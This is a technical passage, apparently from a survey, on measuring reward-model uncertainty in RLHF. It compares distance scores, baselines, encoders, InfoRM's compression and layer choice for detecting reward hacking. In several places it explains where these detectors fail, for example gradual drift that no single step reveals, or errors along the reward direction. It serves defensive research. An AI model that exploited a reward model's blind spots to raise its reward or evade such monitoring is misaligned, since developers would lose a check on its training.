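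The score may still be a useful warning, since it rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward in synthetic tests. Real preference pairs also differ in many directions, so M and N are probably less opposed than in two dimensions. Testing both matrices on the same reward model would show how much the choice between them matters.

Averaging can also make differences cancel out. Suppose two responses differ from their reference responses by (0, 5) and (0, −5). Each difference scores 0.353 under M, but they average to zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that the penalty on the average is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. They see this as an advantage because too much caution can keep a policy from improving. The cancellation makes sense for a linear head, where no single error in the weights could overrate both of the two responses. But a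 developer who wants to find particular bad responses has to score each one separately.

### Choosing the baseline response

A new response from the policy isn't part of a pair, so a difference score needs a second response as a baseline. For AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues allow any acceptable answers, such as responses that annotators chose or responses from the SFT model. They also ask that the true reward of these answers be positive on average, but preference pairs can't confirm this because they don't determine the zero point of the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a single fixed vector as the baseline, the most common embedding in the data.

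Another option is to use the other responses in the policy's own group. Reinforcement learning with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO, computes the advantage of response i in a group of K as

Aᵢ = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (rᵢ − rⱼ)

The advantage is an average of reward differences within the group, so these are the differences that training relies on.

The next table compares three baselines on the earlier example, using N. In the first case, the SFT model writes (10, 1) and the policy has drifted to (20, 1) and (20, −1). In the second, the prompt is new, the SFT model writes (30, −1), and the policy writes (30, 1) and (30, −1).

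| Baseline | Score of the drifted response (20, 1) | Score of (30, 1) on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT response to the same prompt | 10.0 | 0.100 |
| Mean of the policy's group | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fixed vector (10, 0) | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Only the SFT baseline detects the drift without also flagging the new prompt. The fixed vector needs no extra text, but it leaves the prompt's contribution in the difference. This matters less in Zhu and colleagues' method, which averages over prompts before measuring the distance.

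The group mean misses the drift because the whole group has moved. A linear head can still rank (20, 1) against (20, −1) reliably, so the current advantages may be sound. But scoring differences can miss gradual drift. A difference of (0.1, 0) scores 0.1, no more than a training difference. If the policy moves by that amount at each of 100 steps, it ends up 10 units away, though no step produces an unusual difference. A group baseline is therefore suited to checking the current ranking, and an SFT baseline to measuring total drift.

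Developers can generate and embed the SFT responses once per prompt and store them, because the SFT model doesn't change. A single SFT response may be unusual, so it's safer to average several, but averaging makes the differences smaller. If responses to a prompt vary independently with covariance C, the difference between two of them has covariance 2C, while the difference between one response and the mean of four others has covariance 1.25C. Squared distances are then about 38% lower than for ordinary pairs, even though the responses are no more familiar. The reference differences should use the same kind of baseline, or the threshold needs adjusting.

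### The order of the two responses

Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their difference vector, but it should not change how familiar the pair is. Developers usually store training differences as chosen minus rejected, which gives the differences a common direction. For example, if annotators tended to choose longer responses, the average difference points towards greater length.

Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean of the training differences, so the same comparison can get a different score when its two responses are swapped. Suppose the training differences along one direction have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A new difference of 2 has a distance of 0, but swapping the responses makes it −2, which has a distance of 4. Including every training difference in both orders moves the mean to 0 and raises the variance to 5, so 2 and −2 both have a distance of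 0.89.

The uncentred matrix needs no such correction, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. Centring can also make the score impossible to compute. If annotators had preferred (10, 1) in all 100 pairs of the example, every chosen-minus-rejected vector would be (0, 2), and the covariance matrix would be all zeros.

The other two formulas are harder to adapt to differences. Cosine distance to a centroid is undefined if the reference set contains each difference in both orders, because the centroid is then the zero vector. Nearest-neighbour distance works if the reference set contains both orders, but the usual scaling to length 1 discards the size of the difference. For two nearly identical responses, the direction of the difference is mostly noise, so the scaled vector could look very unfamiliar.

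### Embedding both responses together

A third design predicts the reward difference directly, without subtraction. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this from a single sequence containing the prompt and both responses. They argue that uncertainty about a single response's reward is ill-posed under the Bradley–Terry model, because s(x) can take any value. Differences between the rewards from an ensemble's members, for instance, may reflect uncertainty about quality or only different values of s(x). If one model gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 6, 7 and 8, the rewards differ by 5 points on each response but would produce identical advantages.

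The argument applies most clearly to measures that try to estimate error in the reward itself. A distance between embeddings can still indicate how unusual a response is, whatever the value of s(x), but a small distance doesn't necessarily mean a small error. For ensembles, a simple remedy is to subtract each model's average reward for the prompt before measuring disagreement.

Xu and colleagues took the last token's hidden state from the joint sequence and passed it through a fixed set of 4,096 random cosine functions. Call the result ψ. They then computed

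u = √(1 + 10 ψᵀ S⁻¹ ψ), where S = 0.001 I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ

S has the form of the Fisher information, with a joint embedding of the pair in place of the difference vector. The joint embedding still contains information about the prompt, so u can respond to unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar differences. But the order of the responses can affect the embedding, so the researchers trained on both orders and averaged the two scores when using the model.

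They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks of reward model accuracy. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as u rose, and average u was higher on the benchmarks than on HelpSteer2. They then sent the pairs with the highest u to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with those from sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

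| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, highest u sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. With the judge deciding every pair, it was 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending the judge 42.5% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, gave 86% of the improvement from judging every pair, compared with 36% for random selection. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing by uncertainty was still more accurate for the same running time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6%, while random selection reached 89.1%.

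The gain in policy training was less clear. Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train policies with RLOO on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of training pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction, so these differences could be due to chance.

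These experiments show that u finds pairs on which the model is often wrong. They compare u only with random selection, so they don't show that a joint embedding works better than a difference vector or a single-response score. The joint design also takes more computation. Covering every pair in both orders takes 12 passes through the model for a group of four responses and 240 for a group of 16. Difference vectors need only one pass per response, plus subtractions that take almost no time.

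### Choosing which pairs to label

Difference scores can also guide which pairs to label next. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about the pairs whose differences the existing data cover worst. In the example, labelling a pair with the difference (10, 0) would raise the first entry of N from 1 to 101, and the score of that difference would fall from 10 to 0.995. Labelling another pair with the difference (0, 2), which the data already cover well, would barely change the scores.

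Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested a related approach called D-optimal design. It selects the batch of pairs that gives the Fisher information matrix the largest determinant, which makes the fitted weights as precise as possible overall. The connection to distance is exact for a single pair if we leave out the weights p(1 − p):

det(N + ddᵀ) = det(N) (1 + dᵀN⁻¹d)

The most useful pair is then the one with the highest difference score. Restoring the weights also makes the method avoid pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

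The experiments compared eight selection methods using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Gold reward models supplied the labels. For the same number of labels, D-optimal selection and a variant that also accounts for earlier labels were best at ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and at picking the best one. They were also more stable than the other methods, which included one that uses only the difference vectors and one that selects only for close calls. Both parts of the Fisher information therefore seem to matter. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes this approach as more principled than earlier rules of thumb.

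The formula is exact only for a linear head on fixed embeddings. Shen and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of a small network and retrained the network after each batch, so the features changed as labels arrived. Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such local approximations is understudied.

Selecting pairs differently can also cover the shared directions. Shen and colleagues tried comparisons across prompts, in which a labeller decides whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt. The difference vector then includes the difference between the prompts, and the label gives some evidence about s(x). In most cases, this improved the reward model for the same number of labels, even though the ranking test compared only responses to the same prompt. These comparisons may be harder for people than for a gold reward model,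 which can always subtract one score from another. But if the gold model was trained only on pairs within prompts, that subtraction includes its arbitrary values of s(x).

### The case for single-response scores

The encoder can fail on an unfamiliar prompt even when the difference between two responses is familiar. Suppose (0, 2) represents added detail, which people valued in the training conversations. For a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, added detail should lower the reward. But a linear head gives (0, 2) the same value on every prompt, so added detail will still raise the reward unless the encoder represents the new prompt well enough to produce a different vector. Such failures can be severe, as when Razin and colleagues' mathematics-trained reward models did no better than chance on general chat and code. A difference score might rate many of the pairs those models ranked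 wrongly as familiar, while a single-response score can at least detect the change of topic.

Single-response scores are also easier to use. They can be computed for one response without a baseline, and developers can combine them to compare responses. *RewardUQ* describes the usual method, which gives each response an interval r ± βu around its reward. The lowest plausible lead of one response over another is the bottom of its interval minus the top of the other's. This calculation adds the two uncertainties, even when they come from the same source. In the example, with β = 1, the responses (30, 1) and (30, −1) have a combined uncertainty of 0.447, but their difference scores only 0.100 under N. For (20, 1) and (10, 1), the combined uncertainty is 0.258, but the difference scores 10. The combined uncertainty is therefore too high when the responses share an unfamiliar prompt, and too low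 when they differ on something that annotators never compared.

Developers can make s(x) less ambiguous by changing the training. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* are trained with a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. The penalty is proportional to 9 for rewards of 1 and 2, and to 169 for rewards of 6 and 7, so the members tend towards rewards that average zero within each training pair. This convention makes the members' scores comparable but adds no information to the labels, and the rewards for a pair of excellent responses would average zero just as they would for a pair of terrible ones.

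Labels on individual responses add the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses labels for whether a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, and models that quality as a Gaussian variable with mean r and standard deviation s. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine r and s. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, then r = 1 and s = 1. In a simulation, this method recovered both r and s, which preference pairs alone could not do. The standard deviation describes variation in the quality judgements, so it doesn't replace a distance score. But fixing r this way makes it meaningful to ask how wrong a single reward might be. Xu and colleagues accept that good ratings of single responses would solve the problem they describe, and object mainly that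 such ratings are scarcer than preference pairs.

With ordinary preference data, a developer can compute both scores from the same embeddings. The scores should be kept separate rather than added, because they require different remedies. A high single-response score with a familiar difference suggests that the prompt is new, so the developer should label pairs for similar prompts or give the prompt less influence on training. An ordinary single-response score with an unfamiliar difference suggests that the policy is changing something annotators never compared, so the developer can penalise the response or ask annotators to compare it with its baseline.

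## Using the reward model's own features or a separate encoder

Most of the scores described so far take their embedding from the reward model. A developer could instead use a separate encoder, such as a general text embedding model not trained on preference data. The reward model's features contain everything the reward depends on, but training may have erased other differences between familiar and unfamiliar text. A separate encoder keeps more of those differences, but it may not represent the property that the policy is exploiting.

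### What each encoder can miss

A reward model computes the reward from its last-layer embedding, so two responses with different rewards must have different embeddings, and a policy can't raise the reward without changing the embedding. Using these features also takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes them when it scores a response.

A separate encoder has no such link to the reward, so it can give nearly the same embedding to two responses that the reward model scores very differently. For instance, an encoder trained to group texts by meaning might embed a story almost identically with or without the word "galactic", even if the reward model gives the word a large bonus.

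Suppose each response has a topic, a quality level and a number of stock phrases, and each property has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set. The reward model's features record only quality and stock phrases, while the separate encoder's features record only topic and quality. The table shows the Mahalanobis distance after one property changes by 6 standard deviations.

| Change in the response | Reward model's features | Separate encoder |
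|---|---|---|
| New topic | 0 | 6 |
| More stock phrases | 6 | 0 |
| Better quality | 6 | 6 |

Whether the zero in the first row is a fault depends on how well the reward model ranks responses on the new topic. If it ranks them as well as before, the separate encoder gives a false alarm. If it does no better than chance, the zero misses a serious failure. The zero in the second row is a fault whenever the reward model overrates stock phrases. Neither encoder can distinguish a real improvement from an unfamiliar response.

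A separate encoder stays the same when developers retrain the reward model, so they can compare distances across versions and keep the stored statistics. Using one requires a second pass over every response, though the encoder can be much smaller than the reward model.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) credits the concept to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020). According to the paper, a Gaussian process (a statistical method with built-in uncertainty) placed on top of a network's features has low uncertainty near its training data, so it also has low uncertainty about any unfamiliar input mapped there. Changing the distance formula doesn't help, because every formula starts from the same features.

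The usual explanation is that training rewards a network only for telling its training examples apart. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), a network can discard much of its input because spurious correlations may be enough for it to do well on the training data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this to neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers to give all inputs of one class similar or identical features.

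A reward model has no classes, so the argument has to be adapted. With a linear head, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the chosen response's embedding is −(1 − p)w, where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. For the rejected response, it is (1 − p)w. Training therefore pushes the two embeddings apart along w. The loss doesn't directly preserve or erase the other directions, which change only because all directions depend on the same network parameters.

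This makes total collapse less likely in a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model and trains briefly. Zhang and colleagues argue that last-layer features remain general after fine-tuning, while the head depends closely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer of a network on a small, cleaner dataset made the network much less reliant on spurious correlations. They also cite an experiment in which a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still classified well once it had a head fitted to correct labels. These results show that useful information survives fine-tuning, but not that the features still separate every kind of unfamiliar text from familiar text.

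Partial loss of information matters less for Mahalanobis distance than for the other formulas. Suppose the reference set has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, an unfamiliar text lies 10 standard deviations from the mean, and fine-tuning shrinks that direction by a factor of 100. The reference set's spread shrinks by the same factor, so the text is still 10 standard deviations away, while its Euclidean distance along that direction falls from 10 to 0.1. Regularizing the covariance matrix removes this protection. Adding 0.01 to each variance leaves the original Mahalanobis distance at 9.95 but reduces the distance after shrinking to 0.995. And if the network caps the coordinate, so that every large value becomes 2, no rescaling can recover the differences between those values.

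In tests on image classifiers, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that combining residual connections with a limit on how much each layer's output can change when its input changes reduced collapse. Adding a loss for reconstructing the input did not prevent it. A residual layer outputs x + f(x). If f never changes by more than half as much as its input, two inputs that differ by 1 produce outputs that differ by at least 0.5, so the layer can't merge them. Transformers have residual connections but normally no such limit on f, and pooling reduces many token vectors to one, so a reward model's architecture does not rule out collapse.

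*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests checking for collapse by comparing how far familiar and unfamiliar inputs are from a reference point, such as the mean. An unfamiliar input has collapsed if it lands on exactly the same point as a familiar one. The two inputs would then have the same distance, so if the two groups' distances don't overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs tested has collapsed. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because different points can be equally far from the mean. Developers can run this check on a reward model with text that they know is missing from its training data.

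### Why a higher reward means a larger distance

The link between reward and features also limits what a distance score can tell us. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings. With a linear head, the rewards of the reference set have the mean r̄ = w · μ and the standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw). For a new response with embedding e and reward r,

r − r̄ = w · (e − μ) = (Σ^½ w) · (Σ^−½ (e − μ))

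By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first length is s and the second is the Mahalanobis distance D, so

D ≥ |r − r̄| / s

A response whose reward is 5 standard deviations above the reference mean therefore has a distance score of at least 5. This holds whether the response is much better or the reward model overrates it, because the calculation doesn't use true quality.

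The squared distance is D² = z² + q², where z = (r − r̄)/s is the standardised reward and q is the distance in directions uncorrelated with the reward. The next table uses the weights w = (1, 2) and the reference set from the first section, which has mean (4, 3) and variances 2 and 0.5. The reference rewards have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

| New embedding | Reward | z | D | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
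| C = (4, 6) | 16 | 3 | 4.24 | 3 |
| E = (9, 5.5) | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F = (8, 1) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All of E's distance comes from its high reward, so D adds no information beyond the reward. F has an ordinary reward but is unusual in a way that the reward alone doesn't show. A developer who computes q as well as D can therefore tell whether a score reflects more than the reward. But q isn't a better detector in every case, since it would stay at 0 for a policy that exploits an error exactly along E's direction.

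The reward's practical effect on the distance depends on the number of dimensions. For a Gaussian reference set with n dimensions, D² has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). A response with z = 5 that is otherwise typical has an expected D² 24 above the mean. This is about 0.27 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, which is hard to detect in a single response, but 1.5 standard deviations in 128 dimensions. Compressing the features therefore makes high rewards, including deserved ones, easier to detect in the distance.

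The uncentred form has a similar limit. If rᵢ are the rewards of the reference responses, then

√(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≥ |r| / √(Σᵢ rᵢ² + λ‖w‖²)

Zhang and colleagues get their upper limit on the reward error by applying the same inequality to the error in the weights instead of the weights themselves. Both limits hold, so a large score can mean that the reward may be wrong, that it is high, or both.

A separate encoder does not have this limit. Its distance can stay small when a response improves in a familiar way, such as when a correct answer replaces a wrong one on the same topic. For the same reason, the distance can also stay small when the reward model is badly wrong.

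### How InfoRM compresses its features

InfoRM, from Miao and colleagues, takes a middle course. It measures distance in the reward model's own features, but only after compressing them.

A language model first turns the prompt and response into a hidden state. A linear layer, the encoder head, maps this state to two lists of 128 or 256 numbers. The first list contains the means mⱼ of the compressed coordinates, and the second determines their variances vⱼ. During training, the model draws each coordinate at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance:

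sⱼ = mⱼ + √vⱼ εⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise

A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then turns the vector s into a reward. This MLP decoder replaces the usual linear head.

The training loss has two terms. The preference term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the decoded rewards. The compression term is the KL divergence between each response's Gaussian distribution and a standard Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance for every response. For one coordinate it equals

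½ (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

Training adds up this penalty over all coordinates and both responses, then multiplies the sum by a weight β. A coordinate's penalty is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, because the coordinate is then pure noise and carries no information about the text.

Suppose a coordinate has m = 1 for the chosen response, m = −1 for the rejected one, and v = 0.25 for both. Its penalty is 0.82 per response, which adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair when β = 0.1. If the decoder uses this coordinate directly as the reward, the chosen response scores 2 points higher on average. The preference loss then falls from 0.69, its value for an even guess, to about 0.15 with the noise included. This reduction is much larger than the added penalty, so training favors keeping the coordinate. A coordinate that records the language of the conversation would add the same penalty, but training turns it into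 noise because it has the same value for both responses and doesn't help predict which one people chose.

The same happens to a property on which paired responses never differ. An ordinary reward model can keep an arbitrary weight on it, but InfoRM's decoder receives only noise in its place. The policy then has much less to exploit, but the distance score can't detect a change in the property either. Compression doesn't remove a misleading property that predicts preferences. If people in the training data usually chose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the compressed representation may keep it. Even so, Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

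A detector of responses that exploit the reward can discard information about language, topic and format, as long as the reward doesn't depend on it. Research on feature collapse warns against a similar loss, but that loss is a problem for detecting unfamiliar text in general, which requires this information. InfoRM discards it and still judges responses about as well as a standard reward model or better. On familiar test data, its accuracy was within half a point of the standard model's in seven of eight comparisons and 2.4 points higher in the eighth. On RewardBench, it was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate, depending on the base model.

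The inequality from the linear head doesn't hold exactly for an MLP decoder, which can be very steep in places. A small movement in the compressed layer can then change the reward by many standard deviations. Miao and colleagues' theoretical argument for their distance assumes a linear reward, which simplifies the model they trained.

Their argument also assumes that the features average zero and that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. The matrix of differences is then about twice the matrix of single responses, so the two kinds of score would agree up to a constant. Independence is unlikely in ordinary features because both responses share a prompt. Compression may bring the two matrices closer by removing features that depend only on the prompt. If so, the choice between single responses and differences matters less in InfoRM's space than elsewhere.

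### How strong the evidence for the compressed space is

Miao and colleagues report that the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked were outliers in InfoRM's compressed layer for four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each tested on 15 datasets.

Much of the evidence consists of histograms of Mahalanobis distance and two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which keep near neighbours together but distort larger distances. The histograms are more reliable, but readers still can't tell from them how many hacked responses a given threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

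The labels are also narrow. The instructions to GPT-4 list three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal, and long stretches of irrelevant content, so a response that exploits the reward model in another way would count as normal. A response with one of these faults counts as hacked even if the reward model gave it a low reward. All three faults are fairly easy to spot, and the published examples include many long, rambling answers. Comparing the distance with simple measures such as response length would show how much the compressed layer adds beyond them.

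An example shows how Mahalanobis distance could separate the hacked responses when Euclidean distance did not. Suppose the reference responses have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the hacked responses are shifted by 0.5 in the second direction. The typical Euclidean distance from the mean rises only from about 2.00 to 2.06, but the typical Mahalanobis distance rises from about 1.4 to 5.2 because the shift is 5 standard deviations in that direction.

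The cosine distances all clustered near zero, which suggests that the vectors share a component much larger than the differences between responses. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the features average zero, and it suggests that the KL term, which pulls each response's features towards zero, doesn't make them average zero on new data.

The evidence against a standard reward model's features is much weaker than the evidence for InfoRM's. It comes from the plot in which many of the outliers were normal responses. The features seem to keep so much irrelevant variation that hacked responses don't stand out, which is the opposite of feature collapse, where unfamiliar responses get features similar to those of familiar ones. But Miao and colleagues didn't report Mahalanobis distances in that space, and the choice of formula might matter as much there as it did in InfoRM's layer.

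### Why ordinary features worked in another study

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary last-layer features and found that their uncentred score rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The two studies tested different things, so their results may not conflict on whether a standard reward model's features are good enough.

| | Miao and colleagues, standard reward model | Zhang and colleagues |
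|---|---|---|
| Measure | Position in a two-dimensional map | Uncentred form in the full space |
| Sign of failure | GPT-4 finds one of three faults | Proxy reward exceeds gold reward |
| Main evidence | Individual responses | Curves over training and a plot against the reward gap |

The difference between individual responses and averages could explain much of the conflict. Suppose hacked responses score 0.3 standard deviations higher than normal ones. A randomly chosen hacked response would then outscore a randomly chosen normal one only 58% of the time, and the two groups would look mixed on a map. But the mean of 64 responses would shift by 2.4 standard errors, which is easy to see on a training curve. The same features could therefore help with monitoring a run even if they were nearly useless for filtering single responses.

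Zhang and colleagues derived their score to track errors in the reward. There is no particular reason to expect it to track needless refusals, which a reward model may score correctly. They turned off the KL penalty in this experiment to provoke severe overoptimization, and larger shifts are easier to detect.

Part of the positive result may also follow from the inequality above. When the proxy rewards are positive, the lower limit on the distance rises as training raises them. The gap to the gold reward grows over the same steps. It would be useful to predict the gap from the proxy reward alone, then check whether adding the distance improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the score mostly measures how far training has progressed.

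The formula affected results even with the features held constant. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the same embeddings, using 2,000 randomly chosen training examples. On a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue, it behaved much like their own score. On Reddit summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, although the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. Such a false alarm could lead a developer to blame the features when the formula is at fault.

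Scoring the same responses in both spaces, with the same formula and labels, would settle the question directly. Until someone does that, the evidence doesn't justify ruling out ordinary features, but a developer who wants to use them to flag single responses should test that use specifically.

### Generic and reward-tuned starting models

*RewardUQ* provides the closest evidence on whether preference training improves features for measuring uncertainty. It compares four methods, each starting from either Qwen3 or Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Qwen3 is a family of generic language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

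Two of the methods freeze the starting model and train only a head on its embeddings. One uses a Bayesian linear head, and the other uses 20 small neural networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The other two also adapt the language model. One trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, and the other trains a DPO policy with dropout and measures how its implicit reward varies. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench.

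A comparison counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. Let a be the accuracy, c the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and f the share that are confident and wrong. The main measure is

score = c / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − f / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. If 80% of predictions are correct, 60% are confident and correct, and 5% are confident and wrong, the score is 0.714 − 0.139 = 0.575.

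Both methods with frozen features did much better when they started from Skywork than from generic Qwen3. With generic features, they did worse than the two methods that adapt the language model. The Bayesian linear head had the highest scores in most settings, although the 20 small networks beat it when both trained on UltraFeedback. Reward-tuned models were more accurate and made more predictions that were confident and correct, so the gain didn't come only from wider or narrower intervals. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from generic models, could have benefited from reward-tuned ones.

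The gains shrank as models got larger. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident errors didn't fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose, and the score penalizes this. In the example above, suppose a larger model raises accuracy to 90% and confident correct predictions to 80%, but confident errors stay at 5%. The penalty for those errors rises from 0.139 to 0.179, because half of the errors are now confident instead of a quarter. The total still improves to 0.691, but by less than if confident errors had fallen too.

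Predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for most methods and model sizes, with errors typically below 0.10. But the intervals from the 20 small networks became much less reliable on the generic 32-billion-parameter model. *RewardUQ* suggests overfitting as a possible cause. Because a larger encoder can make uncertainty estimates less reliable, a developer who changes the encoder's size should check the score again.

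These results favour reward-tuned features, but they don't isolate the effect of tuning. The Skywork models were trained on millions of extra preference pairs, so their features may carry more information about what people prefer. A new head on such features needs to learn less from its own dataset, which would improve its accuracy and its uncertainty estimates.

The Bayesian head's formula may also put generic features at a disadvantage. It scores each response separately, using a matrix built from the differences between the two responses in each training pair. Zhu and colleagues' example showed that this can raise false alarms even on training examples. A generic embedding probably contains a lot of information about the prompt, which the two responses share, so the differences don't cover it. Each response would then get a wide interval, and few comparisons would count as confident. Scoring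 the difference between the two responses would remove the shared part and could show whether generic features are really worse or only badly matched to the formula.

*RewardUQ* also doesn't test a separate encoder in the sense used here. Its new head computes the reward only from the generic models' features, whereas an existing reward model doesn't use the features of a separate encoder added alongside it. The test pairs come from a fixed benchmark instead of a policy in training, so the results are weak evidence about responses that a policy has found by optimizing the reward.

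### Checking a separate encoder before using it

The reward model's own features are the better starting point for detecting drift that raises the reward, because such drift must change them. A separate encoder is more useful for computing a second score, mainly to detect changes of topic, language or format that the reward model's features may no longer capture.

To check how well a separate encoder's embeddings predict the reward, developers can fit a linear regression on the reference responses and then apply it to responses that the policy writes at several points in training. If the actual reward rises by 4 points but the predicted reward rises by only 0.5, the regression doesn't account for the other 3.5 points. A distance computed from the same embeddings may also miss whatever caused that part of the increase.

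The same regression gives a weaker version of the earlier inequality for the separate encoder. The encoder's Mahalanobis distance must be at least the number of standard deviations by which the predicted reward, rather than the actual reward, exceeds its reference mean. If the predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, the distance in this example could be as small as 0.5 for an average response, however large the actual gain. The unexplained 3.5 points may reflect a real improvement that the encoder doesn't represent, so a developer should read some of the responses with the largest unexplained gains before penalising them.

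## Choosing the layer and the pooling rule

A reward model with 32 layers computes 32 vectors for every token, so a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens yield 32,000 vectors. Most distance scores need a single embedding vector, which the developer gets by choosing a layer and a rule for pooling its token vectors.

The common default is the last token's vector at the last layer, because the reward head takes that vector as input. Zhang and colleagues tested only the last layer and suggested that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates. Studies of reward models describe what the layers contain, but the studies that directly compare distance scores across layers and pooling rules use other tasks, such as text classification and summarization.

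### How the reward forms across layers

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP, which processes each token on its own. If h₀ is the last token's starting vector, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the two additions in layer ℓ, the final vector is

h = h₀ + Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

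Apart from a final rescaling step, the reward w · h is therefore a sum of contributions from the individual layers.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) multiplied the running vector by w after every layer and recorded where the gap between the chosen and rejected responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, this happened about 90% of the way through the layers for all four types of preference tested. In ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 objectives, it happened 64% to 78% of the way through on average and varied a lot from pair to pair. The ArmoRM figures are rougher because Nadaf had to use the average of the 19 objectives' weights in place of w.

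Even when the gap appears late, earlier layers may store the information along a different direction, which multiplying by w would miss. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in language models that were not reward models. It used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from one layer's vectors. A probe at layer 2 predicted preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, but the probes' direction settled only from about layer 26.

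Nadaf also compared two ways of finding the components that matter most. The first measures how much each component contributes to the reward. By this measure, the last layer's MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. The second copies a component's output from one response into the computation for the other and measures how much the reward changes. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP output changed the reward by 30 points, partly because every later layer depends on the first. The swapping test used only one pair per type of preference. Still, its results suggest that large contributions from the last layers are weak evidence that those layers alone determine the reward.

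The reward loss acts on the last layer directly, through w, and on a middle layer only through the layers above it. Middle layers may therefore keep more of what the model learned about topic, style and form in pretraining. If so, they could help detect text that is unfamiliar in ways the last layer no longer represents because of feature collapse.

### Evidence for late and middle layers

The best evidence for using a reward model's last layer comes from Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Probing Preference Representations*. They trained linear probes to predict six properties of a response, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, from the reward model's vector for the end token. They compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma one. The last layer consistently did best in both models.

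This comparison favours late layers for a reason unrelated to preferences. Before the first layer, the end token's vector is the embedding of the end marker, which is the same for every text. The token picks up information about the response gradually, through attention, so its vector at layer 4 may be uninformative even if the vectors of the response's own tokens are not. Averaging the response's token vectors at each layer would have shown whether the early layers lack useful information or the end token has not yet picked it up.

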